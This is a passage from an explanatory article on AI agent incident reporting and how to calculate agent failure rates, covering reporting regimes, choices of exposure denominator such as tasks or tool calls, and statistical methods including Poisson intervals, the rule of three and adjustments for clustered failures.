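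In cybersecurity, laws that made companies report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. Such a law can increase the number of official reports while reducing harm to consumers.

Voluntary reporting can capture the near misses that mandatory systems leave out. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system that accepts only major harm would have missed nearly all of them. Wei and Heim cite fear of liability as a common reason people don't report incidents. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Survey answers are weaker evidence than a change in behaviour, but this result suggests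 that confidentiality could considerably increase the number of reports.

Who runs the reporting system also matters. Mandatory reports usually go to a regulator because it can investigate and impose penalties. But companies and employees may trust a regulator less, and it may avoid asking for reports that would make its own work look bad. A body with no power to punish avoids both problems, though it can't force a company to fix anything.

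Authorities can also learn of more incidents by accepting reports from more kinds of sources. A study of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft estimated that US aviation authorities received reports of 91% of them. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to accept reports from users, shops, banks and model suppliers as well as the agent's maker.

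### Aviation's voluntary scheme

Wei and Heim describe the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers use it to report mistakes and hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but it assigned ASRS to NASA, which has no regulatory power over them. NASA removes details that identify the reporter, and the FAA generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry in designing the system from the beginning. Since 1975, ASRS has received more than 2 million reports, some about hazards that no other source had revealed.

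NASA nevertheless warns users that the data can't show how often an event happens. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports aren't a random sample. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude has a good reason to report it, since reporting can protect against a penalty, while a pilot who noticed a confusing runway sign has less to gain. The reports can still establish a minimum. If pilots describe 300 separate cases of entering a runway without permission, at least 300 probably happened, but the true number could be 400 or 4,000.

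To go further, researchers would need to know what share of events people report. They have this figure for the wildlife collisions, but nobody has it for most events in ASRS or for failures of AI agents.

Copying ASRS doesn't guarantee reports. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. AI companies might behave more like the railroads than the airlines. Wei and Heim point out that AI companies compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no labour unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary schemes. AI also causes harm in many industries, so there is no single group of professionals to recruit as reporters.

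### The case for wider duties

Supporters of wider reporting duties can point out that current laws cover little. If a maker learned from its logs that its agent had deleted thousands of users' files, no AI law would clearly require it to tell anyone. Outsiders can't get this information themselves. Minor failures can also be early signs of serious ones, since an agent that emails the wrong person a shopping list might later send the same person a medical record. Evidence from data-breach laws suggests that a duty to report could make companies more careful even if regulators did little with the reports.

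The usual objection is that regulators couldn't handle the volume of reports. A company whose agent placed 10 million orders a year and got 4 in every 1,000 wrong would file 40,000 reports a year if it had to report every error. Wei and Heim warn that low reporting thresholds can flood a system with reports of little use. Overlapping rules add to the work. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other.

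A common form would reduce that duplication. The OECD's 29-field common reporting framework is meant to let different countries record incidents in the same way, and the European Commission says it will align reporting under the AI Act with the OECD's work wherever possible. But under the OECD's definition, a rights violation must be serious to count as a serious incident, while the AI Act's wording includes any breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Commission's draft adds its "large scale" condition partly to exclude minor breaches. The OECD also has a category for ordinary incidents, such as small financial losses, which the Act doesn't require anyone to report.

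Liability is a harder objection, because a company may fear that a customer will use its report in court. Some companies deliberately keep fewer records for this reason, so a badly designed reporting duty could leave investigators with less information than they have now. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company about the regulator, but a customer could still sue. Stronger legal protection would probably bring in more reports, though it could also make it harder for victims to prove what happened.

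Privacy is a problem because a detailed report about leaked medical records may expose the records to more people. The Code of Practice lets companies remove information where EU law requires it, but an investigator may need some of that information to find the cause of the incident.

These objections apply mostly to individual reports. For minor failures, a law could require each maker to submit quarterly totals by type of failure, along with the number of tasks its agents carried out. The maker of the agent with 40,000 wrong orders would then send four reports a year, without any customer's details. It would still need to find its failures and might still fear lawsuits over the totals. Serious incidents would still need individual reports, because authorities couldn't tell from a total why a child went to hospital.

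### Usage figures

None of the four regimes requires a company to include usage figures in its incident reports. California's reports must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The European Commission's Code of Practice has the longest list of items to report, which includes patterns in near misses but not the number of tasks or users. The Code mentions the number of users only as a factor that can make a model riskier.

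An authority therefore can't tell from the reports alone which company's agent fails more often. The AI Office could ask for the missing figures on systems it supervises, where the text on EUR-Lex lets it demand information by formal decision and fine companies that supply incorrect or misleading answers. It would have to specify the information it wanted, including whether a "task" meant a whole shopping trip, a single order or each click.

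## Choosing a measure of exposure

Miles are a convenient unit of exposure for driverless cars because the car's own instruments count them, a mile is the same length for every company, and a crash could happen in any mile. AI agents have no equivalent unit. One request may need a single step and another several hundred, and people can disagree about where one job ends and the next begins.

Santoro calls the choice of an exposure measure the "denominator problem" and considers it the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. His hardest case is a hospital. To get a rate of harm, the hospital could divide its number of harms by every output its AI produces, by every recommendation that a clinician responds to, or by every patient visit during which the AI was running. A single visit can trigger hundreds of outputs that no clinician sees, so dividing by outputs would give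 a far lower rate than dividing by visits. Santoro adds that each choice implies a different view of who is responsible.

Exposure is easier to measure for agents than for some other kinds of AI. A company that runs a shopping agent can log every step the agent takes, whereas nobody can count all the deepfakes that exist. The company still has to decide which count to divide failures by, and outsiders may not get to see any of the counts.

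### Nine possible units

| Unit | What it measures | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People who used the agent during the period | The company that runs the agent; surveys can estimate it |
| Sessions | Connected series of turns between one user and one agent | The company that runs the agent |
| Tasks | Jobs that users gave the agent, such as ordering the week's groceries | The company that runs the agent, once it has a rule for separating tasks |
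| Turns | Stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping | The company that runs the agent |
| Tool calls | Single uses of a tool | The company that runs the agent, the model supplier, and each tool's provider for its own tool |
| Running time | Hours that the agent spent working | The company that runs the agent |
| Human working time | Hours that a skilled person would have needed for the same tasks | Nobody directly, so someone has to estimate it |
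| Irreversible actions | Actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email | The company that runs the agent, if it labels them; a shop or email service sees its own share |
| Money moved | Payments that the agent made | The company that runs the agent, the shop and the bank |

### Users and sessions

Companies often announce how many people use a product, so users are the easiest denominator to find. But some people use an agent far more than others. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. People with access from the launch in July 2025 made up 4.3% of users but sent 18.9% of the requests on which the agent acted. On average, they sent nine times as many of these requests as people who got access when Comet opened to everyone in October. If every request were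 equally likely to fail, they would also have had nine times as many failures per person as the October group.

Much of this gap comes from timing. By the end of the study, the first group had been able to use Comet for 15 weeks and the last group for about three. A maker can correct for this by dividing by user-weeks, so that someone who joined three weeks ago counts as three user-weeks. That would reduce the gap to less than two to one. The remaining difference could still make failures per user fall as an agent reaches more casual users, even if the agent hasn't improved.

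The number of users is also a poor measure of how much work they delegate. Santoro makes the same point about hiring software, which nearly every large American company uses, although nobody knows how many hiring decisions it affects. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. Among people with personal accounts who used ChatGPT or Codex over four weeks, fewer than 1% used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the output the two products generated for them. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users and messages to become less informative as people delegate larger jobs.

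Sessions also vary widely in how long the agent works on its own. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski et al., 2026) compared two Perplexity products, Search and the more autonomous Computer, using sessions that began with nearly identical requests. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds. A failure rate per session would treat these as equal exposure, although Computer had about 47 times as long to make a mistake.

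The number of actions in a session depends on the product too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, and each user prompt led to about ten actions, or roughly 40 actions per session. *Jenius Agent* (2026) describes a much smaller deployed agent that averaged 2.4 turns per session and 1.15 tool calls per turn, or about three calls per session. If both agents failed once in 1,000 actions, the coding agent would have about 14 times as many failures per session.

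Some session counts also leave out work that an agent does without a person present. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from its study, although such use made up a substantial share of activity. A maker that left these sessions out of its count but included their failures would overstate its failure rate.

### Tasks and turns

Tasks are usually the closest match to what users care about, but someone has to decide what counts as one task. If a user asks an agent to arrange a weekend in Lisbon, and it books a flight, a hotel, a restaurant and a museum, that could be one task or four. Suppose the agent arranges 1,000 such weekends and gets one booking wrong in 10 of them. It failed in 10 of 1,000 tasks if each weekend is a task, and in 10 of 4,000 if each booking is.

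The rule also has to exclude requests in which the failure couldn't have happened. Yang, Yonack and colleagues counted a request to Comet as agentic only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email. A web search alone didn't qualify. People often use agents just to ask questions. In one week of June 2026, Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, so about two in five used none. The agent couldn't have wrongly deleted a file in those turns, though it could have given a wrong answer.

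A category that sounds right can still be much too broad. Shopping for goods accounted for 9% of Comet's agentic requests, but most of these involved searching for products or summarising information about them. Buying was not among the ten most common tasks, so it appeared in at most 3.3% of all requests. Dividing wrong purchases by all shopping requests would therefore have made the rate at least two and a half times too low. The data are from 2025, and people may let agents buy more now.

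Turns are easier to count than tasks because the software records when the agent starts and stops, but their lengths vary widely. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. A failure rate per turn gives a 45-minute turn the same weight as a 45-second one, although it is 60 times as long.

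An agent can also lower its failure rate per turn by asking more questions. Suppose two agents book the wrong hotel equally often, but one completes each booking in a single turn and the other first asks the user three questions in separate turns. The second agent takes four turns per booking, so its failure rate per turn is a quarter of the first agent's. Its questions may be useful, but here they prevented no failures.

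The amount of work in a turn also depends on the user and on where the turn falls in the conversation. In Anthropic's study of expertise, each prompt from a novice typically led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Johnston and colleagues estimated that the first turn of a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. A maker could therefore see more failures per turn if its users become more skilled or start more new conversations, even if its agent is no less reliable.

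### Tool calls

Tool calls are easy for software to count. Anthropic used them in its February 2026 study of other companies' agents, whose sessions it couldn't reconstruct. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, and Claude labelled each one using the instructions and conversation that led up to it.

| Label | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The action appeared irreversible | 0.8% |
| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
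| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions | 80% |
| The work was software engineering | Nearly 50% |

No other field accounted for more than a few percent of calls, so the averages may not describe shopping agents well. They also cover only one supplier's models. Even among these calls, Claude found human involvement in 87% of those for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% of those for the most complex.

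The labels could be wrong in either direction. Claude's false reports of human involvement make the 73% too high, but the labels may also miss checks that some customers' staff make later, in systems that Anthropic can't see. The figures may also mix real use with tests.

Because Anthropic sampled calls, tasks that need many calls have more influence on the results. Suppose agents carry out 100 coding tasks with 115 calls each and 100 restaurant bookings with 10 calls each. Coding then makes up half of the tasks but 92% of the 12,500 calls. If each booking ends with one irreversible action and the coding tasks have none, 0.8% of calls are irreversible, the same as Anthropic's figure, but half of the tasks include an irreversible action. The real mix of tasks is unknown, so we can't infer from Anthropic's 0.8% how often a user's task includes an irreversible action.

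Tool calls are a poor unit for comparing agents, because different agents need different numbers of calls for the same work. One agent might order shoes by clicking, scrolling and typing on a shop's website, which takes 40 calls. Another might have a direct connection to the shop and need only two. If each gets one order in 1,000 wrong, the first agent's failure rate per call is a twentieth of the second's. An update that made an agent load every page twice would also lower its rate per call without preventing any wrong orders.

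### Running time and human working time

Measuring exposure by running time gives long jobs more weight than short ones, but it makes faster agents look less reliable. If a new version of an agent does the same shopping in half the time and makes the same mistakes, its failures per hour double.

The maker also has to decide which hours to count. Johnston and colleagues included pauses of up to 30 minutes in Codex's running time and left out longer ones, since those often meant the agent was waiting for a person. They also added up the time of agents running in parallel. At the 99th percentile of use, an OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of about 71 hours in an average day. Counting only the hours when at least one agent was running would give no more than 24, and so a failure rate at least about three times as high. This choice matters less for most users outside OpenAI, since about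 two-thirds of them never ran two Codex agents at once during the week studied.

Human working time measures how much work the agent did, regardless of its speed. It would help a manager who wants to compare an agent with an employee. Suppose an agent fails in 1 of 10 tasks that would each take a person eight hours, and in 1 of 100 tasks that would each take five minutes. Its failure rate per task is ten times as high for the long tasks. But it has 0.0125 failures per hour of human work on the long tasks and 0.12 on the short ones, so by this measure it looks almost ten times as reliable on the long tasks.

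The weakness is that the hours have to be estimated. Johnston and colleagues used an AI model to estimate from each user's request how long an experienced person would need without AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users with personal accounts who sent at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Part of this rise could come from people sending more requests, since each one is another chance to pass eight hours. But if typical tasks also got longer, a failure rate per task from December wouldn't be comparable with one from May.

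Anthropic tried a related measure, the price a task would fetch on a freelance marketplace. By this estimate, the average Claude Code session was worth 27% more in April 2026 than in October 2025. Anthropic considers the prices too coarse to take literally and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

### Irreversible actions and money

The number of irreversible actions is a good denominator for failures with lasting consequences, because each such action is a chance to make a mistake that nobody can undo. These actions are hard to label because reversibility can change with time. A shop may let customers cancel an order for an hour before shipping it, so an order placed at noon can no longer be cancelled at two o'clock. The agent's maker needs a fixed rule, such as counting an action as irreversible if the user could not have cancelled it a day later.

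Insurers and banks care about the amount of money an agent moves, because a wrong plane ticket matters more to them than a wrong pair of socks. If money moved is the denominator, the natural numerator is money lost. Suppose an agent spends $2 million in a month and makes 12 wrong purchases of $50 each, with no refunds. It has lost $600, or 30 cents per $1,000 spent. One expensive mistake can dominate a month's figure, as it can with an insurer's cost per order. The figure also leaves out errors such as emails sent to the wrong person and deleted photographs.

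### How the choice changes the result

Suppose a shopping agent makes 12 wrong purchases in a month, all of them final sales. The company's log gives three possible denominators.

| Denominator | Amount | Wrong purchases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40,000 | 0.3 |
| Tool calls | 1,200,000 | 0.01 |
| Irreversible actions | 9,600 | 1.25 |

All three rates are correct, but the highest is 125 times the lowest. The company could advertise one wrong purchase per 100,000 tool calls, while a critic could complain of one per 800 irreversible actions.

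Final purchases would be a better denominator for wrong purchases than any of these, because the tasks include price comparisons and the irreversible actions include emails. If 4,000 of the irreversible actions were final purchases, the agent got 3 in every 1,000 wrong.

The rate per irreversible action also depends heavily on which tool calls are labeled irreversible. Suppose a classifier finds all 9,600 irreversible actions but mislabels 1% of the other tool calls as irreversible. The mislabeled calls add about 11,900 actions, which more than doubles the denominator and lowers the rate from 1.25 to 0.56 per 1,000.

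Now compare this agent, A, with a competitor, B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong purchases | 12 | 18 |
| Tasks | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Tool calls | 1,200,000 | 3,600,000 |
| Irreversible actions | 9,600 | 24,000 |
| Wrong purchases per 1,000 tasks | **0.3** | 0.45 |
| Wrong purchases per 1,000 tool calls | 0.01 | **0.005** |
| Wrong purchases per 1,000 irreversible actions | 1.25 | **0.75** |

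Agent A is better per task, and agent B is better by the other two measures. Counts this small could differ by chance, which the next section covers, but more data wouldn't settle which denominator to use.

That depends on why B takes more irreversible actions. If its users give it longer shopping lists, each task has more purchases that could go wrong, and B may well be the better choice for buying a single item. But if both agents get the same lists and B takes more irreversible actions because it chooses cheap offers that can't be refunded, dividing by irreversible actions rewards B for taking risks that A avoids. The rate per task is fairer in that case, because users decide how many tasks there are.

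### Proxies for outsiders

If makers publish no usage figures, outsiders have to use a proxy, something they can observe that should rise and fall with usage. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and estimated usage of a subset of them from download counts. By this measure, the share of use that went to tools for taking action, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The other tools only read or analysed information.

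This suggests that agents' opportunities to do damage grew faster than their overall use. But an agent may never call a downloaded tool, and one copy might serve thousands of people. Software-related tools accounted for 90% of downloads, so we can learn little about shopping from the figures. Stein's method is better for spotting a trend early. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. Stein also tried the method with Britain's financial authorities to track tools that let agents make transactions.

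*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tests how much an exposure figure can improve a public count of incidents. The study could measure exposure for driverless cars because California required companies to report their test miles. The AI Incident Database listed 39 incidents over a period in which companies reported 23.4 million test miles, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. Even this rate is mismatched, because it includes some incidents from outside California but only miles driven in the state.

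The numerator was a bigger problem. California also required companies to report collisions, so the study could compare those reports with the database month by month. The correlation was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised it to 0.20. When the driverless-taxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the database rose because the suspension attracted press coverage. Since the database count followed press coverage, an accurate denominator would not be enough to correct the rate.

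The study had no measure of exposure for deepfakes, so it built a proxy from GitHub, a site where programmers share software and can star projects to bookmark them or show approval. It added up the stars of eight deepfake tools and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, since old tools fall out of use. It also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention.

From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Adjusted for stars and searches, however, the rate was close to its historical average. The study does not establish whether deepfakes had become less risky or the number of stars had simply grown faster than the number of incidents.

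Halving the weight of stars every 6 or 12 months didn't change the study's main finding, a lasting rise in risk from March 2022. This makes the finding less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it doesn't show that stars track the number of deepfakes people make, since someone can star a tool without running it or make many deepfakes without starring anything.

The study concludes that experts, rather than a formula, should interpret such figures and classify each type of incident into a phase, such as rare or rapidly expanding. This is sensible when the data are poor. But the authors tried out the expert reasoning themselves, on well-known events in the history of driverless cars, so we can't tell how well a panel would judge a newer harm.

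App downloads and web searches would have the same weaknesses if used to estimate how much people use consumer agents. An outsider could test these proxies if a maker ever published the number of tasks its agent handled in two different quarters. If tasks tripled while downloads rose by only a tenth, downloads would be a poor measure of exposure. Until someone runs such a test, these proxies can suggest whether use is growing, but they aren't a sound basis for calculating a failure rate.

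### Matching the unit to the question

A useful rule is to start with the decision the rate is meant to inform, and divide the number of failures by whatever that decision would add or remove. Someone deciding whether to let an agent order their groceries would be adding grocery orders, so they need failures per grocery order.

| Question | Denominator |
|---|---|
| Should I let the agent order my groceries? | Grocery orders |
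| Should the agent ask before it sends an email? | Emails sent |
| Which of two connections to a shop works better? | Tool calls, if both need the same number of calls per order |
| How long can the agent safely work alone? | Running time, with short and long turns shown separately |
| Would an employee make fewer mistakes? | The same tasks, or human working time if the tasks differ |
| How much should an insurer charge? | Orders or money moved, separated by size of loss |
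| How many people does the agent let down in a year? | Users over the year, with people who had a failure as the numerator |

Two checks can catch most bad choices of denominator. First, the failure must have been possible in every unit counted, so wrong purchases shouldn't be divided by the number of price comparisons. Second, the agent shouldn't be able to increase the denominator without doing more for the user. This rules out page loads and messages, which the agent can increase by reloading pages or asking needless questions.

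A suitable unit can still hide differences between groups. Santoro argues that rates of harm from medical AI should be broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can look acceptable while one group does much worse. For the same reason, the maker of a shopping agent would have to count orders with a dietary restriction separately to give the parent of an allergic child a useful failure rate.

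## Calculating a failure rate and its uncertainty

The example shopping agent in the last section made 12 wrong purchases in 40,000 tasks in a month, or 0.3 per 1,000 tasks. Final purchases would be a better denominator, but the arithmetic is the same. If the agent did another 40,000 similar tasks the next month, it might make 9 wrong purchases or 15 without having become better or worse. The maker should publish an interval with the rate, a range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced the count.

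### The Poisson model

The simplest model assumes that every task has the same small chance of going wrong and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. The number of failures then follows a *Poisson distribution*. If the agent would average λ failures over many months of 40,000 tasks, the chance of exactly k failures in one month is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. With λ = 12, the agent has an 11% chance of exactly 12 failures and a 69% chance of between 9 and 15.

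The maker knows k and wants to estimate λ. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is 6.2, the λ at which 12 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 21.0, the λ at which 12 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 40,000 tasks gives a rate of 0.16 to 0.52 failures per 1,000 tasks. If many makers calculated intervals this way and the model's assumptions held, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

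*Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* (Akaishi, Ishii and colleagues, 2022) explains the same calculation for neurological diseases, where doctors divide relapses by years of follow-up. In its example, one study has 10 relapses in 20 patient-years and another has 50 in 100. Both rates are 0.5 a year, but the confidence interval is 0.24 to 0.92 for the first study and 0.37 to 0.66 for the second.

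The interval's width relative to the failure rate depends on the number of failures observed, so measuring a more reliable agent's rate equally well takes more tasks. Halving that relative width takes about four times as many failures.

A common shortcut is k ± 1.96 × √k, which gives 5.2 to 18.8 failures here. It works for large counts, but for small ones it puts the upper limit too low, which understates how often the agent could plausibly fail. It is also a mistake to use a formula for proportions when one unit of exposure can contain several failures. For Akaishi and colleagues' second study, that formula would give an interval of 0.40 to 0.60, which is too narrow. For failures as rare as 12 in 40,000 tasks, exact methods for rates and proportions give almost the same interval.

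### When nothing has gone wrong

An agent with no recorded failures has a rate of zero, but its true rate could be higher. If each task has a chance p of failing, the chance that n tasks in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

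If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, which is called the *rule of three*. After 40,000 tasks without a wrong purchase, the maker can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 40,000, or about 1 in 13,000. Some software gives 3.7 ÷ n because it calculates a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one.

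Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tasks without a failure. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a test of agents that configure computer networks, sets roughly this standard for damage to existing services, because network operators already expect that level of reliability. At 40,000 tasks a month, the shopping agent would have to run for seven and a half months without a failure, and its maker would probably change the model before then. A test that allowed one failure would need about 474,000 tasks. Makers of driverless cars face the same problem when they try to show a low failure rate per mile.

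*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons because some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a complication can rule out only a complication rate above about 10%.

The rule also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city survey in which nobody reports a burglary. This result is much better evidence that burglary is rare if 99% of residents responded than if 10% did.

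The maker can adjust for incomplete detection if it knows its recall, the share of failures it finds. With a recall of 60% and no detected failures in n tasks, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3 ÷ (0.6 × n), or 5 ÷ n. The maker would then need 500,000 tasks with no detected failures to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000.

### Comparing two releases

Suppose the maker releases a new version, which makes 6 wrong purchases in its first 40,000 tasks. The rate has halved, from 0.3 to 0.15 per 1,000 tasks, and the maker wants to announce this.

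If the two releases were equally reliable, each of the 18 failures would have been equally likely to come from either one, like 18 tosses of a coin. The chance of 6 or fewer heads is 12%, and so is the chance of 6 or fewer tails. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 24% of the time, so the two-sided *p-value* is 0.24. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance.

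The p-value isn't the probability that the releases are equally good, and a high p-value doesn't show that nothing improved. An interval for the ratio of the two rates is more informative. Here it runs from 0.15 to 1.44, so the new release's failure rate could be anywhere from 85% lower than the old one's to 44% higher.

If two releases are equally reliable, each one's expected share of the failures equals its share of the tasks. A release that handled 60,000 of 100,000 tasks should have 60% of the failures. When each group has more than about 10 events, Akaishi and colleagues recommend a formula based on the F distribution. In their example, two groups had 50 and 80 relapses and their rates differed by 38%, but the p-value was 0.08.

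Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant, so checking for overlap is not a reliable substitute for a test. With three times as many tasks and the same rates, the old release would have 36 failures and the new one 18. Their intervals, 25 to 50 and 11 to 28, would still overlap, but the p-value would be about 0.02.

The maker can calculate in advance how many tasks it needs. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the failure rate from 0.3 per 1,000 tasks, it needs about 165,000 tasks for each release, four times as many as it had. With that many tasks, it would expect about 50 failures from the old release and 25 from the new one.

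If the maker compares 20 types of task separately, it should expect about one p-value below 0.05 even if nothing has changed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment on how agents handle faulty tools, accounts for this with the Holm correction, which requires smaller p-values when there are more tests.

### One bug or one user causing many failures

The Poisson model assumes failures happen independently, but one bug can cause dozens. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) analyses one developer's ledger of 118 AI agent failures, most from a six-week period. Outdated documentation caused 48 of the 118, and the problem kept returning after the developer added new checks.

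Kegler (2007), in *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality*, solved the same problem for homicides, since one incident can have several victims. The method treats the incidents as independent and the deaths within each incident as connected. It multiplies the variance, a measure of how much the count would vary by chance, by

sum of the squared cluster sizes ÷ total failures

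Suppose one bug caused 5 of the shopping agent's 12 wrong purchases and the other 7 were unrelated. The sum of the squares is 5² + 7 × 1² = 32, so the variance is 32 ÷ 12, or about 2.7 times as large as in the simple model. To get the interval, the maker divides and multiplies the rate by

exp(1.96 × √32 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.5

The adjusted interval is 0.12 to 0.76 per 1,000, compared with 0.16 to 0.52 before the adjustment. It is approximate because it is based on only eight independent events.

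Ignoring clusters makes intervals too narrow. In Kegler's data, 25 incidents had 31 young victims, and adjusting for clustering made the interval 19% wider. In simulations with similar clustering, the unadjusted 95% interval contained the true rate only about 90% of the time, and about 85% of the time when clusters were larger and more common. The adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time in all of these simulations, though it performs less well if the number of incidents varies more than the Poisson model predicts.

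Failures can also cluster by user. If one person runs the agent 3,000 times with the same confusing shopping list, that person may account for half of the failures. One remedy is a *bootstrap* that resamples users. The maker draws users at random from its records, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has drawn as many users as the records contain. It calculates the failure rate for this sample, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each user's tasks stay together, so the interval reflects the chance of having included or missed a user with unusually many failures.

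The choice of cluster depends on what the failures have in common. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* resamples tasks because its experiment used the same 24 tasks repeatedly. *The Agent Incident Registry* resamples records grouped by website, but warns that its interval may still be too narrow because one attack campaign can appear on several sites.

Makers don't always know what connects the failures. They can quickly check whether a Poisson distribution fits by comparing the variance of the weekly counts with their mean, because the two are equal in that distribution. Weekly counts of 1, 5, 2 and 4 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3.3, which fits the model well. Counts of 0, 0, 12 and 0 have the same mean but a variance of 36, twelve times the mean. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found variances 12 to 14 times the mean in its data on driverless cars and deepfakes.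 It therefore used the *negative binomial* distribution, which resembles the Poisson but allows the variance to exceed the mean.

### A changed model or a changed mix of tasks

Calculating a single rate also assumes that the agent stayed the same throughout the period. Suppose the maker replaced the model partway through the month. The old model made 9 wrong purchases in 15,000 tasks (0.6 per 1,000), and the new one made 3 in 25,000 (0.12 per 1,000). The overall rate of 0.3 per 1,000 isn't accurate for either model. If both models had the same true rate, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

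If an agent's model changes during the measurement period, splitting both the failures and the tasks at the moment of the change gives a separate rate for each model. A failure belongs to the model that carried out the task, even if the user complained after the change. If there are many versions, Poisson regression can compare them while adjusting for other differences. *Methods for stratification of person-time and events* describes how medical researchers prepare data for this by splitting each patient's follow-up time by age and calendar year.

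The overall rate can also change because users give the agent different work. For example, the failure rate could rise if users mostly had the old release buy groceries but have the new one book more travel, which is harder.

| Type of task | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 3 failures in 30,000 (0.1 per 1,000) | 1 failure in 20,000 (0.05 per 1,000) |
| Travel | 9 failures in 10,000 (0.9 per 1,000) | 14 failures in 20,000 (0.7 per 1,000) |
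| All tasks | 12 failures in 40,000 (0.3 per 1,000) | 15 failures in 40,000 (0.375 per 1,000) |

The new release has a lower failure rate for both types of task, but its overall rate is a quarter higher. *Standardisation* removes the effect of the mix by applying the new release's rates to the old release's tasks, of which 75% were groceries and 25% travel:

0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.7 ≈ 0.21 per 1,000

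This is lower than the old release's 0.3, so the apparent deterioration came from the change in tasks.

However, one grocery failure is too few to give a reliable rate. A second method avoids this problem by applying the old rates to the new tasks. At the old rates, the new release would have had 2 grocery failures and 18 travel failures. It had 15 failures in total instead of the expected 20, a ratio of 0.75. *Estimating the standardized incidence ratio (SIR) with incomplete follow-up data* explains that the usual interval for such a ratio treats the observed count as Poisson and the expected count as fixed. For 15 failures, that gives 0.42 to 1.24. The true interval is wider, because the expected 20 comes from only 12 failures by the old release. The new release may well be better, but the maker doesn't have enough data to be confident.

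Neither method works for a type of task that the old release never did. The maker should leave such tasks out of the comparison and report their failure rate separately.

### Late and missing reports

Late reports make the latest month's count too low. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports an average delay of 170 days for driverless-car incidents. The curve fitted to these delays has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports raises the average. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day. Because delays differ so much between types of incident, a maker should measure its own.

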